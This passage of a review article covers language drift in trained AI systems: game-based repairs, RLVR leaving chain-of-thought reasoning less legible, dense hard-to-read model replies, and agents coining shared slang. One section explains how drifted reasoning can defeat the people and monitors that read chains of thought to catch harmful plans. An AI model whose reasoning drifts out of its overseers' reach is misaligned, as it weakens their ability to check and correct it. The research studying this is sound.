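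The final row of the table offers better support. There the listener beats people by eight points at understanding sentences that people wrote, a gap too large to be sampling error. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, since people scored 97% in the earlier test where a human speaker chose the captions. The listener was probably getting something from the messages that an English reader could not. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much harm pragmatic drift does.

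Measuring that harm requires people, because the gap depends on what a person takes the message to mean. A machine that never trained with the speaker can partly substitute for a person, as the fixed listener did in 2020. In a similar swap by Jacob and colleagues, the executor won 65.7% of games with the instructor it had trained with, but 48.4% with one that had only learned to imitate people. Some of that drop may be due to the second instructor's weaker strategy rather than a change in meaning.

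Researchers still use people for the final test. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a speaker to describe objects in photographs, using a machine listener that predicts where a person would look after each word. After training, people found the right object 80.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, and the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0. Speakers trained with listeners that did not predict gaze reached as much as 86%, but their descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words on average, more than most people would use to point something out.

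## Has later work stopped language drift?

Within about a year of the 2020 paper, researchers found several ways to reduce drift in small games, but language models in 2026 still drift. The early methods kept the reward and changed either what the speaker learned between rounds or which listeners it played with.

### Repairs in small games

Lu and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Each generation learns its language from a limited number of examples, so regular patterns tend to survive and irregular ones to disappear. In their method, seeded iterated learning, a copy of the speaker, called the teacher, plays the game for a while and begins to drift. The original speaker, called the student, then briefly learns to imitate the teacher's messages. A copy of the student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats.

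They tested this on the game of translating from French through English into German. Ordinary training on the task raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score where it was. But when the researchers stopped seeded iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising.

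In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), Wang, White and colleagues traced drift to overconfident listeners. In their game, a speaker describes one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a fixed listener already trained on captions. The speaker minimizes −log L(t|m), where L(t|m) is the probability the listener assigns to the target t after message m. The speaker has no captions of its own, so it can learn English only through the listener.

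The researchers compared a vocabulary of 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), all from the captions, with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000. They then tested the speakers on new games.

| Vocabulary | Success with training listener | Success with unfamiliar listeners | Tokens that occur in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the speaker with the large vocabulary had learned almost nothing that other listeners could use. Its own listener had never seen most of the tokens it sent. A well-calibrated listener would give each picture a probability of about one third when it received an unfamiliar string. But this one made confident choices, and training led the speaker to strings for which those choices happened to be right.

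Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble of listeners trained on different data and averaged their probabilities. Suppose a nonsense message makes three listeners each certain of a different picture. The average is one third for each picture, so the speaker does no better than by guessing. A proper caption leads all the listeners to the same picture. With 30 listeners, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar listeners narrowed, and the share of tokens from the captions rose from 1% to 48%.

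About half the tokens still fall outside the captions, and the unfamiliar listeners were networks of the same kind, not people. But overconfidence is a plausible explanation for one of the puzzling results from 2020, that the multi-task speaker improved with its fixed listener but not with people.

### A growing population

Lazaridou's own follow-up also used many partners. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argued that a fixed group of agents is not enough because its members gradually adapt to one another and settle on the same private conventions, so they let the group grow.

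Each round of training has two steps. First, a listener practises with every speaker in a store of past speakers. Then the newest speaker practises with that listener, studies human captions again and joins the store. A separate speaker learns in the same way from a growing store of listeners. The listener's training minimizes

Σ loss_S(φ − α∇loss_S(φ)),

where φ stands for the listener's weights, α is a step size and the sum runs over the stored speakers S. This favours weights that work well with each speaker after one small adjustment to that speaker. A convention that only one speaker uses does little to reduce the sum. English does more, since every speaker has studied the same captions.

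The main test was a game with photographs, nine distractors and 5,000 human captions. A speaker that had learned only from the captions scored 24.2 BLEU, and the new method raised this to 29.3. A simpler method, which kept a fixed group and periodically reset some members to their caption-trained state, reached 28.4, so much of the gain did not depend on a growing population. In a second game, where the speaker described English sentences in German, the score rose from 20.8 to 25.2. The speaker reached 24.6 without any game training when the researchers changed only how it picked words from its probabilities.

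BLEU cannot detect pragmatic drift, so Gupta and colleagues also had people play the photograph game, 1,000 times as listeners and 400 times as speakers. The new agents did better than all the other trained agents in both roles and came closest to the accuracy of two human players. Success also barely fell when the researchers trained five pairs of agents separately and then swapped the partners.

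This is better evidence than most of the earlier repairs had, because people took part, but it does not fully test the 2020 proposal. The speaker saw only the target, so it could not adapt its description to the distractors. It was also repeatedly retrained on human captions of the same kind of picture used in the game, with a final round before the test. Gupta and colleagues left learning from general human language to future work.

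### Why rewarding answers leaves the reasoning free

Current language models learn from reward on a much larger scale, often without a partner. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gives an answer that a program can check. In the simplest version it receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sullivan and Koller, who cite the 2020 paper for the concept of language drift, write the expected reward for a question x with correct answer y in a form equivalent to

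Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought z. Nothing in this formula depends on how z reads. If the model replaces one chain of thought with another that leads to the right answer equally often, the reward stays the same. The only reader that has to make use of the reasoning is the model itself, which changes along with it, much as the joint listener changed along with the speaker in 2020.

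Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training on worked solutions puts an upper bound on drift, because its loss covers every word of the reasoning. RLVR has no such bound, which makes drift possible but not certain, so they also compared the two kinds of training in an experiment.

They used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each method. To measure legibility, they cut off every chain of thought at ten different points and showed the fragments, without the question, to three other small models. They counted reasoning as more legible the more often these models could guess the original model's final answer. In the table, a negative difference means reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after supervised training.

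| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RLVR | Correct after supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. It often gave the right answer and then generated new questions, so much of what it needed to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn skills they mostly lacked. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new through RLVR.

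One of Llama's answers shows the drift. In the problem, a man takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives him a 30% discount. After RLVR, the model wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", although $100 was the price of the grooming. It then took off the discount and correctly answered that the grooming cost $70.

The evidence for less legible reasoning is fairly good for Llama and Gemma, since the difference remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. The explanation is less certain because it relies on comparing those two models with Qwen, which differs from them in more than its starting ability. The readers were also small models rather than people, and it is easier to guess the answer from a fragment if the final sum happens to come early.

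Sullivan and Koller also had the models read the reasoning of other copies trained the same way. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained with RLVR understood each other's reasoning less well than copies trained on worked solutions did, apparently because each RLVR run had drifted in its own direction.

This matters for overseeing models because people and monitoring programs read chains of thought to work out what a model is trying to do and catch harmful plans early. Even a monitor trained on the same problems may not be able to read the reasoning it is supposed to check. Larger models sometimes write far stranger text than these small ones. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains the line "Ear illusions", apparently unrelated to the text around it. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages considerably lowered models' performance,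 so these passages seem useful to the model even if people can't follow them.

### Must readable reasoning cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller go on to prove that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher reward. They take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor at the frontier without giving up performance. The theorem does not show this, because of how it measures drift. The measure is the KL divergence of the model from human language, over the reasoning and the answer together. It can be split into two parts:

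KL over the reasoning + average KL over the answer, given the reasoning.

The second part grows without limit as the model becomes certain of its answers, even if its English is perfect. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down, and that a model reproduces the whole range of human reasoning exactly. The first part is then zero. The second part is about 0.14 if the model answers wrongly 1% of the time, 0.60 at 0.01%, and 1.06 at 0.0001%. Measured drift from human language therefore increases even though the model's reasoning stays the same.

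Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that on a problem people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning would mostly be wrong too. If a model wrote such reasoning and then gave the right answer, its words could no longer have their usual meaning. This is a fair point about a model that imitates typical human reasoning, but a model could instead write only the correct solutions, in plain English, however rarely people find them. This would also count as very large drift under the measure, because the model no longer makes the mistakes that people make. Readable reasoning may still have drawbacks in practice, but experiments would have to show this, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this theorem in one.

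There is some practical evidence that keeping a model's language readable can lower its performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that an early version, R1-Zero, wrote chains of thought that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. It is unclear how relevant this is to drift, since bilingual people also mix languages, as Sullivan and Koller note. In the translation game of Lee and colleagues, by contrast, the constraints that kept messages close to English also improved the German translations.

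### Replies that are hard to read

Users might not mind drift in a chain of thought if the final replies stayed clear. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined these replies in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collecting conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading or near-leading models, including four of Anthropic's Claude models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty.

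| Feature | Example from a model |
|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |

They also measured the distance between grammatically related words and how often a model used rare word sequences. In essays, all nine models used more rare sequences and more inanimate subjects of this kind than good student writers did. Most of the models also stacked more nouns, put related words further apart and, in conversation, left "that" out of more relative clauses than people do.

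Clark and colleagues checked whether the subject matter required such wording by having a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the features became less common, so the same content could usually be put more plainly. Translation programs favour common wording, which would exaggerate the difference, but the same procedure barely changed the text of the older Llama models. In the Olmo family of open models, the effect was smallest in the version trained only to predict text, larger in the one trained to follow instructions, and largest in the one trained to reason. This suggests that the later stages of training are responsible. Clark and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the replies, so the size of the problem for readers remains uncertain.

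Their explanation is that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards a model for packing information densely more than for being understood. They tested part of this on a small Qwen model that had to turn descriptions of events into English sentences. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token. Every event in the main comparison had a shorter and a longer correct wording, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

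Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model leave out an optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People use both forms, depending on the context. With a length penalty of λ per token and a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of the shorter wording by exp(λ/β) for each token saved. The researchers used a β of 0.04, which makes this factor about 1.3 for the smallest length penalty and 12 for the largest. In training, the preference for short forms did grow more gradually with the KL penalty. The model also began to drop "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "sure that". Of four less closely related choices of wording, only one shifted, and only without the KL penalty.

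In the runs with neither penalty, the model ended up using the shorter form anywhere from never to always, depending on the random starting conditions. The reward did not distinguish between the two wordings, so the outcome depended on chance. This fits Sullivan and Koller's finding that separate runs drift in different directions.

This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but leaving out "that" is a much smaller change than making prose unreadable. Clark and colleagues could not observe how the leading models were trained, so their account of those models is still a hypothesis. The trend is also not uniform, since Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features.

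### Slang without a reward

Groups of language models can also develop their own expressions without being rewarded for it. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, describes Emergence World, a simulation that followed eight small populations of AI agents over days and weeks. In one population, the agents came to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and soon used the phrase without explaining it, though nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026), which Baronchelli co-wrote, covers more than 2.5 million messages from simulated worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few caught on.
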